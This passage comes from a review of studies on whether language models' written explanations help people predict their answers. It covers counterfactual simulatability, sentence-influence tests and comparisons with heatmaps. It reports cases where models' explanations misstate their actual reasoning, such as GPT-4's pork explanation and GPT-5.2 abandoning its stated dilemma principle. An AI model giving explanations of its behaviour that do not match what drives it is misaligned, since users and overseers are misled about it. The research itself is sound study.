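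The test identifies what changes the next sentence, which may have little to do with what supports the final answer. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, so neither counts as an influence. The same problem arose when two facts could each trigger a lender's penalty. A participant who picks the sentence that justifies the target has followed the argument correctly but can still fail the test. The experiment shows that people cannot tell from a chain of thought which sentences influenced which, but they may still understand why its conclusion is right.

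People did better with DeepSeek's reasoning (37.8%) than with Qwen's (20.9%). The gap may partly reflect the choice of questions, because there were only about 25 for each model and the statistical test allowed for differences between people but not between questions.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

A reader who understands why a model gave an answer should be able to predict its answers to related questions. Researchers call this test counterfactual simulatability. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (2023). People read an explanation and judged which answer, if any, it implied for each of several new questions. The score was:

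precision = (new questions where the model gave the implied answer) / (new questions where the explanation implied an answer)

GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it also to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". The explanation was factually correct but misled readers about GPT-4.

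Precision was about 80% on questions with two possible answers. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise, so training a model to write explanations people like may not make them more useful for prediction. The test is harder to apply to longer outputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes that a reader may correctly expect a news summary to mention the main event but cannot predict its wording.

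Precision does not show how much the explanation helped, because people might have predicted many of the answers without it. Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Twenty-eight people saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed question, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it.

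| How the question changed | Predictions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model wrote a related question | 300 | 53% | 53% |
| A premise was reversed | 100 | 36% | 40% |
| Extra facts added | 100 | 76% | 82% |
| A key word replaced | 100 | 76% | 80% |
| A word such as "all" became "some", or the reverse | 100 | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a principle that applied to the new question, but they could also distract people. One participant read that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than some other jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

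Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average, and a stronger model's by about 15. The models could decline to predict, so some of the improvement may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so a model is a poor substitute for a human reader in this test.

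The largest recent study nevertheless relied on models as readers. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025. The models classified people from short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, or resolved moral dilemmas. Five other models predicted the answers to 7,000 similar cases, most of which differed from the original in one or two facts. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

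normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. Gains averaged 43% on diabetes cases but 6% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve despite that principle. Among the ten models with figures in the paper, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

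To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by less for the other families. A model's own explanation was slightly better, but one from another family provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was a good account of why anyone might give that answer.

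Karvonen and colleagues reported less encouraging results in August 2026. They trained Qwen3-8B (2025) and Qwen3.5-397B (2026) on explanations that an AI agent wrote while investigating each model's unexpected behaviour. The trained models' own explanations helped weak predictors judge how edits to a prompt would change the behaviour, but misled strong predictors, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that were often wrong. It worked better to train the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour, and the improvement carried over to kinds of conversation outside the training data. But in a further test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B (2024), each model learned to predict its own behaviour no better than the other model learned to predict it.

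The two studies used different models, but their choice of cases may explain much of the disagreement. Age and chest pain are obvious factors in judging heart disease, so a plausible explanation will often be close to the truth. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour that seemed odd, such as a mistake caused by the names in a program. A plausible explanation is least likely to be right in such cases, which are also where users most need an explanation.

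Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) predict the effect of an edit from the original conversation. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases where the edit mattered.

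### Generated text compared with heatmaps

The reliance experiments broadly agree with the earlier ones. Chatbot explanations made people accept wrong answers as well as right ones, as the highlighted words and written arguments did in Bansal and colleagues' study. Visible contradictions made people more cautious, as mismatched photographs did in the bird study. Sources and highlighted maze paths reduced reliance on wrong answers by giving people something to check.

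Unlike a heatmap, which can only show where to look, text can state a rule. Hong and Roth's participants did best when an explanation gave them a principle to apply. But a false rule can mislead users about more cases than a misplaced heatmap, which concerns only one image. GPT-4's explanation about pork, for example, suggests wrong answers to every similar question about Casablanca.

There is too little evidence to say whether people learn more about a model from text than from a heatmap. None of the experiments with language models set the accuracy of explanations at several known levels, as Baer and colleagues did with heatmaps, and then measured how well people predicted the model. Only one result here compares people's predictions with and without a language model's explanation, and it comes from 28 participants and GPT-4, a 2023 model. The encouraging results for GPT-5.2 and Claude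 Opus 4.5 come from tests in which other models read the explanations instead of people.
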